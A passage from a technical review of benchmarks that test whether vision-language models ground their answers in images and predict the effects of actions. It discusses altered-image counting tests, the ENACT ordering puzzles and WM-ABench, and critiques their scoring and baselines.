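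*Yin and Yang* (2015) had already paired still scenes that differed in small details and had opposite answers to the same yes/no question. A blind model trained on the unbalanced data scored 79% on the unbalanced test and 66% on the balanced one. It would have scored 50% if every scene had been paired, so some questions must still have had one answer that was more likely than the other. Goyal and colleagues used complementary images in 2017 and, according to Ilinykh and colleagues, found that this made models learn more from vision and less from regularities in the language.

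Shelton and colleagues got their questions from people. In one game, a player had to find out whether a task such as dyeing a sheep orange was possible in a place that only their partner could see. The pair lost points if the questioner said words like "sheep" or "orange" first, which encouraged more varied questions. About half of the final questions are yes/no, and the rest are about details such as the type of fence around a garden or the number of cacti.

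GPT-4o scored 50.7% without images, which is not significantly different from chance, and 82.7% with them. With images, it scored 79.6% on yes/no questions and 86.1% on the others, so its advantage did not come from one format. An accuracy of 82.7% also means that it answered at least 65% of the questions correctly in both environments. These results are strong evidence that a VLM can ground its answers in a scene when the question requires it.

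However, Shelton and colleagues gave GPT-4o screenshots from recordings of people who had walked around each environment to find the answer, so it did not have to explore. These people took an average of 279 actions, and only three recordings needed none. An agent would have to choose its own route and might never find the cobwebs. The questions are also about what is present, not the effects of actions.

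### Familiar objects with an altered feature

Per-question balancing keeps a language prior from helping a model, whereas an image that contradicts expectation makes the prior's answer wrong. The model's error can then help show whether it relied on the prior. A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs has given the expected answer, while one that says six has more likely miscounted.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, built 1,392 altered images, including animals with an extra leg, sports logos with an extra stripe and chessboards with a piece missing. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They first tested whether five VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, knew the originals, and all five answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, the models' accuracy averaged 17.05%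 overall and 2.12% for animals, and 75.7% of their answers were ones that would have been correct for the originals.

The models seem to have made many of these errors because they recognised the subject. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose to 38.1% and the share of expected answers fell to 35.1%. Adding the subject's name to the image, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

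Some of the errors seem to have come from extending a pattern in the image itself, not from outside knowledge. One group of images showed newly made grids of dots or tally marks in which a single cell broke the pattern. The models averaged 22.4% accuracy when counting the marks in that cell, and 43.5% of their answers fitted the surrounding pattern. They could not have learned the right count for a new grid from text. Extending a pattern would also be a poor way to predict what happens to one unusual object on a crowded table.

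Some of the images were hard to read. People working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%, so a model's mistake could come from misreading the image. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduced that problem by mostly using small counts and checking every edit by hand. The two images in each of its 554 pairs differ only in the number of one part, such as the ears on a rabbit. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the altered ones, even though each image appeared for only a few seconds. Sixteen VLMs averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual count, far more often than random miscounting would produce.

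The models were worst at noticing missing parts. They gave the usual count for 64 to 67% of images with parts removed, but for only 22 to 36% of images with parts added. Missing parts often matter for predicting the effects of actions. A robot that sees four legs on a chair with only three will wrongly predict that any corner can support a heavy box.

Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced names like "parrot" with "animal" in the questions. This made almost no difference, so the models did not need the name to trigger the expectation. They seem to have used the image to identify the parrot, then answered from what they remembered about parrots.

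When a model answers wrongly, it could have failed to detect the altered part of the image, or detected it and still given the expected answer. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reports that sampling eight answers instead of one raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 percentage points in three models. It concludes that the models had access to the visual evidence but suppressed it. The result does not establish this, because extra guesses would also produce more correct answers by luck. Studies of activity inside the models can test the explanation more directly.

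### Do newer models still answer from expectation?

The newest models in CounterCount still did, though less often than the models Vo and colleagues tested. Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on ordinary images, the highest of any model, but 47.5% on altered ones. Two smaller open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1% on the altered images. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off in these runs, so the results may understate what Sonnet 5 can do in normal use. Turning it on in four open-weight models raised their accuracy on altered images by an average of 3.8 points. Warning all sixteen models that some images might be altered raised their average by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

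Vo and colleagues found that, on the questions they analysed, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then declined as it got longer still. Results on a single benchmark can be misleading. *SABRE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on Vo and colleagues' benchmark but 22.3% on 600 newly generated images. The new test used images from a system designed to find blind spots and had a different mix of questions, so the gap does not prove that the model had merely learned the older test.

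Training can also produce narrow gains. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models to count legs on simple computer-drawn animals. The models' accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and training method. Gains on the other subjects were smaller and less consistent.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether closer views of the evidence help, which matters for a robot that can move its camera. It gave models crops, enlargements and outlines of the altered part of the image. The cropped and enlarged views helped the closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had weak or negative overall effects on several open ones. Without these aids, GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original images and 46.7% on the altered ones. The prompts drew attention to the usual fact before asking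 the question, so these scores reflect the effect of a misleading reminder as well as a surprising image.

Impossible images may be an unfair test, because a model trained on millions of pictures of ordinary dogs has some reason to treat a fifth leg as a shadow or an editing mistake. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses scenes that are unusual but possible, such as a boy writing 110 as the answer to a sum that equals 114. Some of its 4,500 images are photographs, and others are generated.

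They also stopped assuming that all models expect the same thing. Each model first answered every question without the image, and Ma and colleagues dropped the questions it already got right. They then measured how often it kept its original answer once it had the image:

| Model | Kept its no-image answer | Answered correctly with the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6% | 68.0% |
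| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% |

The table includes only questions that these models first answered wrong. Even so, they usually followed the image, but they kept their first answer in more than a quarter of cases, which is a high rate for a robot that has to act on what is in front of it.

In Ma and colleagues' overall results, larger models kept their first answer less often than smaller ones in nearly every comparison within a model family. In the InternVL3.5 family, for example, the rate fell from 51.5% for the smallest model to 30.0% for the largest. Ma and colleagues still conclude that larger models are not reliably better at resisting their priors, which fits the results for some categories of question better than it fits the overall trend. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger open-weight models usually did better, while Vo and colleagues found signs of the opposite in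 two older families. Size seems to help in many cases without removing the problem.

### What each change isolates

The tests differ in what they hold fixed, so a poor result means something different in each:

| Change | What it tests | Other possible reasons for a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Black frames or noise | Whether the model's answers depend on its visual input | Unfamiliar input may disrupt the model |
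| Images of the wrong scene | Whether its answers depend on the correct scene | The new images may suggest a wrong answer |
| Same question, two scenes | Whether it can give the right answer for each scene | It may fail to recognise the relevant objects |
| One altered feature | Whether it reports what is there or what is usual | The change may be hard to see or look like a mistake |

A good result on PQB-EQA is also open to interpretation, because the two environments for a question can differ in many ways and a model might distinguish them by a feature that only happens to correlate with the answer. Pairs of nearly identical scenes contain fewer such features.

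*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark that tests understanding of physical events, including robots handling objects. Each question comes with two nearly identical videos that require different answers. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both (*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, 2026), so giving the same answer twice scores zero and guessing randomly between two options scores 25%. The best model in the 2025 results scored 40.2%, and people scored 92.9%.

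That low score does not measure prediction alone, because a video may show both the event and its result. *The Flip Test* (2026) instead tests video generators on pairs of similar still frames that should lead to opposite outcomes, such as two arrangements of a seesaw. The generators must produce what happens next from each frame. They produced the same outcome for both frames in 72% of real pairs and 89% of simulated ones, so at least one video in each of those pairs was wrong. On the simulated pairs, every model did worse than random guessing.

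These generators are not VLMs, and VLMs may not share their failures. A similar test could show a VLM two photographs of the mug at different distances from the table edge and ask the same question about a push for each. The VLM would answer in words and get credit only if it predicted both outcomes correctly.

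## Ordering images and actions: the ENACT benchmark

Household jobs take many actions, and each one changes the situation for the next. With ENACT, Wang and colleagues tested whether VLMs can follow such a sequence. In the forward puzzles, the model gets a starting image and an ordered list of actions, and must put shuffled images of the results in the matching order. In the inverse puzzles, it gets the images in order and must put the shuffled actions in order.

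### From robot recordings to puzzles

The puzzles come from recordings of a simulated robot doing jobs such as making pizza or chopping an onion. These recordings belong to the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge. BEHAVIOR's *Past Events* lists 10,000 demonstrations for the challenge, totaling more than 1,200 hours, in which people operated the robot remotely. Wang and colleagues chose 29 activities and used one recording of each.

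The simulator records the exact state of every object, and the researchers turned that record into a scene graph, which lists the objects and the relations between them. The graph for one moment in a kitchen shows that the fridge is open, a pizza is on a plate and the robot's right gripper is holding the plate. ENACT uses eleven kinds of fact, including whether an object is open, switched on, cooked, inside another object or held by the left or right gripper.

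A key frame is a moment at which the scene graph changes. The change must last at least 40 frames (about 1.3 seconds) and differ enough from the previous one. This excludes flickers, such as when a pizza briefly loses contact with its plate as the robot carries it. For each puzzle, the software picks between 3 and 10 key frames in chronological order. Something visible must change from each chosen frame to the next, but the software can skip key frames in between. The changed objects must also be visible in both images, except when an object is transformed, as when a pineapple is diced.

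Wang and colleagues describe each change in words and call it an action. In the first action of one forward puzzle, the top cabinet opens and the right gripper lets go of it. In the second, the cabinet is no longer open. The model gets a starting image and two later ones, and has to order the later two, with the open cabinet first.

An action in ENACT is thus a change in the state of the room, not a movement of the robot's arm, and it can cover a long stretch of activity. In Wang and colleagues' example of packing gift baskets, the first two images come from frames 4,150 and 11,360 of the recording. At 30 frames a second, they are four minutes apart, and the action is the visible difference between them.

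Skipping frames makes it easy to produce many puzzles, since there are about 30 million ways to choose 10 key frames from 30. The benchmark has 8,972 puzzles, half forward and half inverse, with roughly 560 of each type at each length. But they come from only 29 recordings, about 309 per recording, and puzzles from the same recording share many images and objects. The results are therefore less certain than they would be with 8,972 independent puzzles.

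### Scoring and chance

Task accuracy is the share of puzzles for which the scoring program accepts the whole order. Pairwise accuracy gives partial credit by measuring the share of individual steps that pass.

Some puzzles have more than one reasonable answer, so the program also accepts certain orders that differ from the recording. For step i, let Vᵢ be the changes visible in both images, Fᵢ all the changes that took place, and Pᵢ the changes implied by the model's answer. An answer that differs from the recording passes if every step meets this condition:

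Forward: Vᵢ ⊆ Pᵢ

Inverse: Pᵢ ⊆ Fᵢ

A forward step must include every visible change but may include others. An inverse step may leave changes out but must not add any.

The same mistake gets different scores under these rules. Suppose the robot opens a cupboard and then puts a cup inside. If a model reverses the two images, its first step goes from a closed cupboard to an open one with a cup in it. That step passes because it includes the opening, even though it also adds the cup. The second step removes the cup and fails, so the model gets half credit. If the model reverses the two actions in the inverse version, both steps fail and it gets no credit.

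The published scores show this effect. On the shortest forward puzzles, GPT-5's pairwise accuracy is 4.0 points above its task accuracy, so about four in ten of its wrong answers got half credit. On the shortest inverse puzzles, the difference is 0.1 points.

Task accuracy is safer for comparing the two types, because a wrong order seldom passes at every step. Wang and colleagues checked how often accepted answers left out part of a change, and found omissions in 1.65% of GPT-5's accepted orders and 2.26% of people's. For single steps, the figures were 15.31% and 3.62%. The check counts only missing changes, so it doesn't show how often forward answers passed with extra ones.

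Chance for a whole order is simple to work out. If L is the number of images including the first, the model has L − 1 items to put in order, which it can do in (L − 1)! ways. Only one matches the recording, so the chance of guessing it is:

1 / (L − 1)!

That is 1/2 for L = 3, 1/6 for L = 4 and 1/362,880 for L = 10. The looser rules raise these figures slightly.

Chance is harder to calculate for pairwise accuracy. In inverse puzzles, a random order puts one action in its correct place on average, whatever the length, so chance is 1/(L − 1), or 11.1% at L = 10. In forward puzzles, chance depends on how often a random pair of images happens to include the right change. Measuring that would require scoring random orders, and Wang and colleagues report no such baseline.

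Without it, low pairwise scores are hard to interpret. Cosmos-Reason1, a small Nvidia model trained on data about the physical world, scored 24.9% on the longest forward puzzles. Wang and colleagues cite its steadier scores on long puzzles as an advantage over models of similar size. But Gemma-3-4b, a smaller general model, scored 25.8% on the same puzzles, and neither model got any complete order right.

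### GPT-5, weaker models and people

Wang and colleagues tested 30 VLMs. The table compares the task accuracy of GPT-5, among the strongest, with that of Idefics3-8B, one of the weakest, and of people:

| Images (L) | Chance | Idefics3 forward | Idefics3 inverse | GPT-5 forward | GPT-5 inverse | People forward | People inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 48.08% | 46.33% | 80.59% | 86.19% | 90.38% | 91.78% |
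| 4 | 16.7% | 16.20% | 16.72% | 62.72% | 72.65% | 92.16% | 90.24% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 2.26% | 2.96% | 47.13% | 59.65% | 89.74% | 88.70% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 0.52% | 1.57% | 33.62% | 43.73% | 85.71% | 88.15% |
| 8 | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 11.58% | 24.04% | 87.02% | 92.28% |
| 10 | 0.0003% | 0% | 0% | 5.00% | 13.00% | 84.00% | 85.00% |

Idefics3 did about as well as random guessing at every puzzle length. Other models also scored close to chance on the shortest forward puzzles, where random guessing scores 50%. Of the 30 models, 17 scored below 55% on these puzzles, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.29%.

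A few models did much worse than chance, probably because they didn't always return a valid list. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 22.73% on forward puzzles with three images and 23.17% on the harder ones with four. The prompt also required models to reply with only the list, without reasoning, which may have lowered the scores of models that don't reason internally before they answer.

GPT-5's forward scores are good evidence that it used the images. The question text lists the actions in order but doesn't indicate which picture has which label, so a model without the pictures can only guess. GPT-5 correctly ordered a third of the six-image forward puzzles, 40 times the chance rate, and 5.00% of the ten-image ones, also far above chance.

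GPT-5's accuracy still fell quickly as the puzzles got longer. Part of the fall is expected, because an order is correct only if every item comes before the one that should follow it, and there is one such pair with three images but eight with ten. If GPT-5 had made independent mistakes at the rate it did on the shortest forward puzzles, it would have solved 0.8059⁸, or 17.8%, of the longest ones, but it solved 5.00%. For the inverse puzzles, the same calculation gives 30.5%, and it solved 13.00%.

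Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to weak spatial memory when part of the room is out of view. That could explain the part of the decline that independent errors don't, but so could having more similar pictures to tell apart. People's scores barely fell, though independent errors would have lowered them from 90.38% to about 45% on forward puzzles. People may have used the rest of the sequence to settle doubtful steps, or most of their errors may have come from a few unclear puzzles. The human scores come from three trained annotators, who all gave the same answer on 184 of the 240 puzzles used to check agreement.

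Wang and colleagues tested models released between August 2024 and August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do. A newer competition, Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents' *ENACT Challenge*, let entrants train on ENACT puzzles and tested their models on a held-out set, but barred closed models. Its leaderboard had no scores in early May 2026, and the organisers planned to announce results at the end of that month. Scores from models trained on the puzzles would not be directly comparable with scores from models that had never practised them.

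### Why the inverse puzzles were easier

GPT-5 did better on the inverse puzzles than on the forward ones at every length. Its task accuracy was 5.6 points higher with three images, 13.4 with seven and 8.0 with ten. For people, the difference averaged only 1.3 points, also in favor of the inverse puzzles.

Wang and colleagues write that all the models consistently did better on the inverse puzzles and that the gap widened with length, but their results include exceptions to both claims. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 51.40% on the shortest forward puzzles and 39.34% on the shortest inverse ones, though the inverse score is so far below chance that it again suggests invalid answers. Gemma-3-4b did slightly better on forward puzzles with three and four images, where it was close to guessing. GPT-5 mini did better on the shortest forward puzzles by pairwise accuracy (87.50% against 85.05%) but not by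 task accuracy (83.39% against 84.79%), so the generous forward rule probably produced this exception. The gap between GPT-5's inverse and forward task accuracy had to shrink eventually, because both scores were approaching zero.

The advantage remains for most of the stronger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are better at reasoning about past events in text than at simulating future scenes visually. The puzzle format is a simpler possible explanation. In a forward puzzle, the model has to find the image that follows the first action and then use it as the starting point for the second. If it picks the wrong image, it compares the next action with the wrong scene. In an inverse puzzle, the images are already in order, so the model can judge each before-and-after pair separately, and one mistake need not cause another.

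Working out an action may also take less information than predicting a whole scene. World Action Verifier, a method for improving world models, uses this asymmetry by having an inverse model infer the action from a small, relevant part of the state (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). This explanation fits ENACT less well, because its forward puzzles don't require predicting a whole scene. For example, a model that has to find the open cabinet can ignore most of the picture.

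Both explanations concern vision and the structure of the task. A third possible explanation is that the models can put many of the action lists in order without looking at the images.

### A teddy bear in a washing machine

One of the inverse puzzles that Wang and colleagues print has these two actions:

1. The washer becomes turned on and is no longer open.
2. The teddy bear is now inside the washer, and the left gripper has let go of it.

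The correct order is 2, 1. A reader can work this out without the images, because the toy has to go in before the robot closes the machine and starts it. A VLM that has learned from text how people do laundry could also answer correctly while ignoring every image.

Longer lists contain similar clues. In a six-image cooking puzzle, the left gripper picks up a frying pan in one action and, in another, releases the pan, with diced cabbage inside, on the burner. The pickup must come first. In a third action, the right gripper picks up a whole cabbage, which should happen before the diced cabbage appears. Only 40 of the 120 possible orders of the five actions satisfy both conditions, so a random guess among those 40 would be right 2.5% of the time, three times the chance rate.

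Common sense can also mislead in this puzzle. In the recording, the right gripper picks up a carving knife last, though a reader might well put that action before the diced cabbage appears. The robot had evidently cut the cabbage earlier, at a moment the puzzle skips. A language prior can thus help with one part of an action list and hurt with another, so its overall effect is hard to predict without a test.

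Wang and colleagues did test whether familiar wording explained the inverse advantage. They gave InternVL3.5-241B, a large open-weight model, 2,304 puzzles with the actions written in ordinary English, as symbolic statements or in an emoji-style code. The advantage survived in all three. The following table averages task accuracy over puzzles with three to six images, since scores on longer ones were close to zero:

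| How the actions were written | Forward | Inverse | Inverse advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 35.2% | 53.3% | 18.1 points |
| Symbolic statements | 34.3% | 48.6% | 14.3 points |
| Emoji-style code | 34.8% | 46.0% | 11.2 points |

The change in wording had almost no effect on the forward scores but lowered the inverse scores by up to 7 points. Familiar phrases may have helped the model sort the actions, or the drop may be noise, because each score in the average comes from only about 145 puzzles. Either way, most of the advantage remained, so Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that ordinary wording was not the only cause.

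The test doesn't address the washing machine problem, because recoding changes the words in the list but not the logical order of the events. Whether the list calls the machine "the washer" or uses a picture of one, it still describes a toy going in and a door closing, so a model that can read the code can work out the order as before. Even if arbitrary symbols replaced the names of the objects, some clues would remain, because a gripper can't release something it hasn't picked up.

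To measure how much that order helps, a researcher would have to run the puzzles without images, as in the blind baselines for other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report no such run, and none without the actions either. The two removals would have different effects on the two types of puzzle:

| Puzzle | Without images | Without actions |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | The model can only guess | It can order the pictures by what usually happens |
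| Inverse | It can order the actions by what usually happens | The model can only guess |

GPT-5 scored 86.19% on the shortest inverse puzzles with images. If it scored 80% without the images, clues in the lists would probably explain the inverse advantage. The format would be a better explanation if it scored 50%.

The forward run without actions matters just as much for judging whether models predict the effects of actions. In one puzzle, a whole pineapple becomes diced pineapple, and a model could order those pictures from the images alone because dicing can't be undone. The cabinet puzzle is a better test of whether the model uses the actions, because a cabinet can go from open to closed or from closed to open.

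Wang and colleagues came closest to such a run when they randomly altered some of the changes in the action descriptions. InternVL3.5-241B's scores barely moved, which they present as evidence that noise in the data did not drive their results. It could also mean that the model made little use of the details, but they don't state how many changes they altered.

A designer could also pair the puzzles, as Shelton and colleagues did with their Minecraft questions. Someone could record the robot twice, once opening the fridge before picking up a paper bag and once doing the reverse. The same shuffled list of actions would then have a different correct order for each set of images. This would work only for actions that can happen in either order, which excludes the washing machine example.

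### Omitted and hallucinated changes

Wang and colleagues also draw a conclusion about language priors from the kinds of mistakes GPT-5 made. They compared each step in its answers with the correct step, calling a missing change an omission and an extra one a hallucination. They sorted some mistakes into smaller groups, such as those where the model had the right object and relation but reversed the direction of the change. On the inverse puzzles, omissions and hallucinations each made up 41.8% of errors. Wang and colleagues call this balance remarkable, and take the number of hallucinations as a sign that models rely on textual priors instead of what they see.

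The balance follows from the format, because a model solving an inverse puzzle only rearranges the list it receives and can't invent a change. If it swaps the two washing machine actions, the bear's entry is missing from the first step and extra in the second, which counts as one omission and one hallucination of the same event.

The same holds for any valid order. Let aₖ be the set of changes in the correct step k, and âₖ the set in the model's step k. The total number of missing changes is:

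Σ |aₖ \ âₖ| = Σ |aₖ| − Σ |aₖ ∩ âₖ|

The total number of extra changes is:

Σ |âₖ \ aₖ| = Σ |âₖ| − Σ |aₖ ∩ âₖ|

The model uses every action once, so Σ |aₖ| equals Σ |âₖ|, and the total numbers of missing and extra changes must be equal. Each mistake in one of the smaller groups accounts for one missing change and one extra change, so the remaining omissions and hallucinations are equal in number too. The two 41.8% shares would therefore match whether GPT-5 had relied on text, misread the images or chosen an order at random.

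The totals can differ on the forward puzzles, where hallucinations made up 43.9% of errors and omissions 37.1%, but the format can produce extra changes there too. In the cupboard example, a model that reversed the two images put the cup in one step too early and then took it out. This would count as one hallucination and one reversed change, although the model had only confused two images. A wrong order often jumps back and forth between distant states, which adds changes that the recorded order doesn't have.

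The share of each error type would be more informative if compared with its share in random orders. If random orders produced about the same mix of errors, the mix would not help explain why GPT-5 failed. Even if GPT-5 produced more hallucinations than random orders did, that would not be enough to show a textual prior, since the errors might come from visual confusion. Wrong answers that consistently followed the usual order of events, such as picking up the knife before the diced cabbage appears, would be better evidence.

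### Real rooms, wide lenses and left hands

To check whether simulated images had distorted the results, Wang and colleagues filmed three real scenes (a kitchen, a dinner table and a workspace), labelled the changes by hand and made 960 more puzzles. InternVL3.5-241B did somewhat better on most of these than on the simulated ones. With four images, it scored 50.00% on forward puzzles and 85.00% on inverse ones, compared with 43.38% and 59.76% in the simulator. Its scores fell as the number of images grew, much as they had in the simulator, and with ten images it scored 0% on forward puzzles and 3.33% on inverse ones.

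The real scenes therefore reproduced both the decline with length and the inverse advantage. The activities also differed, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of realism. The check covered one model, with only 60 puzzles for each length and type.

The camera's lens and height did affect accuracy. GPT-5 mini did significantly worse with a fisheye lens and with the two widest ordinary lenses. Raising the camera half a metre above its usual 1.75 metres lowered the model's pairwise accuracy by 13 points on forward puzzles and 6 points on inverse puzzles, though the 6-point drop was not statistically significant. InternVL3.5-241B's accuracy fell by more than 5 points in the same conditions, but the statistical evidence for those drops was weaker.

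Wang and colleagues attribute the drops to a bias towards the views people normally have. Training on ordinary photographs could well produce such a bias, and it would be a problem for robots with cameras near the ceiling or on their wrists. But a wider lens also makes each object smaller. The images were only 512 pixels across, so a gripper or a cabinet door may have become harder to see. Testing people on the same altered images would help separate the two explanations.

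GPT-5 mini also did better on changes involving the robot's right hand. On inverse puzzles, it wrongly put a right-hand change in place of 18.6% of left-hand changes, and a left-hand change in place of 9.5% of right-hand changes. Wang and colleagues compare this with the share of people who are right-handed and call it a human-like bias.

The recordings could explain most of that difference. The reported standard errors imply about 1.7 right-hand changes for every left-hand one, so even a model with no preference would more often replace a left-hand action with a right-hand one than with another left-hand one. The annotators also did better on right-hand changes, so those changes may have been easier to see or to put in order. A fairer test would mirror the images and swap "left" and "right" in the action lists, which should not change an unbiased model's score.

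### Choosing an outcome and predicting one

In ENACT's forward puzzles, the model is given all the later images and only has to put them in order. It can compare them with each other and rule some out, and once it has placed all but one, it can place the last by elimination. This is easier than predicting a result without any images of the possible outcomes, as a robot must do when deciding whether to push a mug 5 or 20 centimetres. The format also spares researchers from judging whether a generated picture is accurate, which is one reason Wang and colleagues chose it.

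The action list makes the task easier still. An ENACT-style action for the mug would be "the mug is no longer on top of the table", which gives the outcome. The model only has to find the picture that fits, without predicting whether a push of a certain length would take the mug over the edge. To test that prediction, the list would have to describe what the robot did, such as a 20-centimetre push to the right, and leave the model to predict the result. WM-ABench, Gao and colleagues' benchmark, comes closer to this with single actions.

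A high forward score would therefore show that a model can match described changes to images and keep track of them over several steps, but not that it can predict what an action will do. Even at this easier task, GPT-5 put 95% of the ten-image forward puzzles in the wrong order, although it had a description of every change and a picture of every result.

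## Predicting the outcome of a single action

In the prediction tasks of WM-ABench, Gao and colleagues' benchmark, the model gets one or more images of a scene and a short description of what happens next, such as a robot arm pushing an object. It then chooses which of four images shows the outcome. Unlike ENACT's action lists, WM-ABench's questions don't always describe the result of an action.

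### What WM-ABench covers

The benchmark's questions are divided among 23 dimensions. Sixteen concern perception, such as which of two objects is larger, which started moving first, or what path a sphere took. The other seven concern prediction. Three of these involve a single step: a physical event like a collision, a movement by a robot or car, or an arm handling an object. Two involve several actions in a row, and two involve causes that act together, as when two balls strike a third.

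Gao and colleagues generated the images in simulators, which let them change one property of a scene and hold the rest fixed. They count six simulators, but two are versions of the same program, ManiSkill. The item counts in their appendix add up to about 105,000 questions, of which 28,423 test prediction. For the human scores, they had three people answer each of 50 questions per task and used the majority answer.

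### Wrong answers from another action or another starting point

If the three wrong pictures showed a different room, a model could find the right one without taking the action into account. Gao and colleagues therefore produced wrong options by rerunning the simulator with one thing changed.

Suppose the mug starts 10 centimetres from the edge of the table and the arm pushes it 20 centimetres towards the edge. The simulator produces the correct picture, which shows the mug on the floor. To make the first kind of wrong option, the designer runs a different action from the same starting scene, such as a 5-centimetre push, which leaves the mug on the table. To make the second kind, the designer keeps the 20-centimetre push but changes the starting scene, perhaps by placing the mug 60 centimetres from the edge. Both options are counterfactual because they show what would have happened with a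 different action or starting scene.

Some wrong options show the result of a different action in the same scene, with the same table, mug and lighting as the right answer. A model can't rule these out by matching pictures to the starting scene, so it has to take the action into account. Other wrong options show the result of the right action, such as a push, in a different scene. To reject those, the model has to check the scene as well as whether the picture looks like a push.

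Each kind of wrong option leaves open the shortcut that the other blocks. If two of the three wrong options came from visibly different starting scenes, a model that ignored the action could rule out both and score 50% by guessing between the remaining two, although Gao and colleagues put chance at 25%. A model could also combine the shortcuts, first keeping the pictures that match the scene and then choosing the one that best fits the verb. How well this works depends on how much of the picture can be guessed from the verb.

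As with ENACT's forward puzzles, the useful ablation would keep the pictures and leave out the action. Gao and colleagues report no such run.

Real video can't show what a different action would have done in the same scene, and its continuous background can give the answer away. *WorldPrediction* (Chen, Chung and colleagues at Meta, 2025) deals with this by showing a model the scene before and after an action and asking which of several clips, all taken from other settings, shows that action. The correct clip shares no more background with the two images than the wrong ones do, so the model has to recognise what kind of change each clip would bring about. This is an inverse problem, because the model infers the action from its outcome rather than predicting the outcome from the action.

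### Lifting, pushing and colliding

Gao and colleagues ran 11 models on the full question sets. They later added GPT-4.5, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but tested these four on only 100 questions per task. The table gives the best score in each group. Random guessing would score 25% on every task.

| What the model has to predict | People | Best of the 11 main models | Best of the 4 later models |
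|---|---|---|---|
| Car moves or turns | 98% | 76.6% | 85% |
| Indoor robot moves or turns | 98% | 70.9% | 87% |
| Objects collide | 100% | 47.5% | 60% |
| Object slides | 98% | 51.9% | 78% |
| Object drops | 86% | 60.1% | 79% |
| Arm drops an object | 100% | 95.3% | 96% |
| Arm lifts an object | 100% | 91.9% | 83% |
| Arm pushes an object | 100% | 33.5% | 50% |
| Car makes several moves | 78% | 61.1% | 66% |
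| Indoor robot makes several moves | 90% | 43.8% | 67% |
| Arm pushes, then picks up | 80% | 55.7% | 44% |
| Arm picks up, then rotates | 82% | 45.5% | 54% |
| Two balls strike a third | 84% | 40.2% | 41.5% |
| Two arms push together | 88% | 51.3% | 47% |
| Two arms lift together | 100% | 51.0% | 57% |

A score near 50% on 100 questions is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so small differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. The gains on navigation and sliding are too large to be explained by chance alone. The later models barely improved on causes that act together.

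The paper's text gives Qwen2-VL's lifting score as 91.4%, but the results table has 91.9%. The text later gives 57%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the highest lifting score among the newer models, but that score is for two arms lifting together. With one arm, o3 scored 83% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76%, so the newer models could still predict a simple lift.

Qwen2-VL scored 91.9% on lifting and 20.0% on pushing, although both tests used the same simulator and the same kind of arm. All 11 main models scored between 18.4% and 33.5% on pushing. People got all 50 of their pushing questions right, so the pictures must have held enough information to answer them, even though the sample question that Gao and colleagues print doesn't give the direction or length of the push.

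The verbs may explain much of the contrast. "Lift" and "drop" indicate where the object ends up, so a model can look for the picture with the object in the air or on the table and check that the rest of the scene matches. With "push", the model has to work out the final position from where the arm and the object are, as in the mug example. The two-arm lift fits this explanation if some of its wrong options show the object raised by one arm, because "lift" would then match more than one picture. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a run without the action would help to settle it.

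Predictions were usually worse over several moves than over single moves. Qwen2.5-VL scored 76.6% on single moves by a car and 61.1% on sequences. A model with 76.6% accuracy on each of two independent moves would get both right about 59% of the time (0.766²), so the car sequences may have been no harder than two separate moves. Indoors, Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 70.9% to 34.7%, below the 50% that the same calculation gives. The comparison is rough because the wrong options differ between tasks. NVILA, a smaller model, scored 4.2% on the indoor sequences. Random guessing would score about 25%, so NVILA must have consistently preferred some type of wrong picture.

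Gao and colleagues also rebuilt eight of their dimensions from real images, with about 50 questions each. They conclude that simulation probably introduced little bias, because tasks that were hard in simulation were also hard with real images. However, all eight models they retested were worse at predicting the effects of both lifting and dropping with real images than in simulation. Qwen2-VL's lifting score fell from 91.9% to 53.3%. The real-image questions did not cover pushing.

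### When the model has identified the moving object

A model that misperceives a scene will probably predict the wrong outcome even if it understands the physics. To find out how many errors arose this way, Gao and colleagues looked again at the collisions, slides and drops. They asked the models whether anything in each scene was moving, and what colour and shape it was. They kept only the items on which every model had answered all three questions correctly, which removed about 30%.

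The models hardly did better on the items that remained. The table gives the change in each model's prediction accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Collisions | Slides | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.09 | +1.67 | +3.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 | −0.52 | +4.02 | +1.50 |
| Qwen2-VL | −0.62 | +1.36 | +1.94 |
| InternVL2.5 | +0.36 | +1.15 | +2.95 |

These changes understate the link between perception and prediction, because the full set includes the items that passed the filter. Let K be a model's accuracy on the items kept and D its accuracy on those dropped. If the filter removed 30% of items, then:

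K − (0.7K + 0.3D) = 0.3(K − D)

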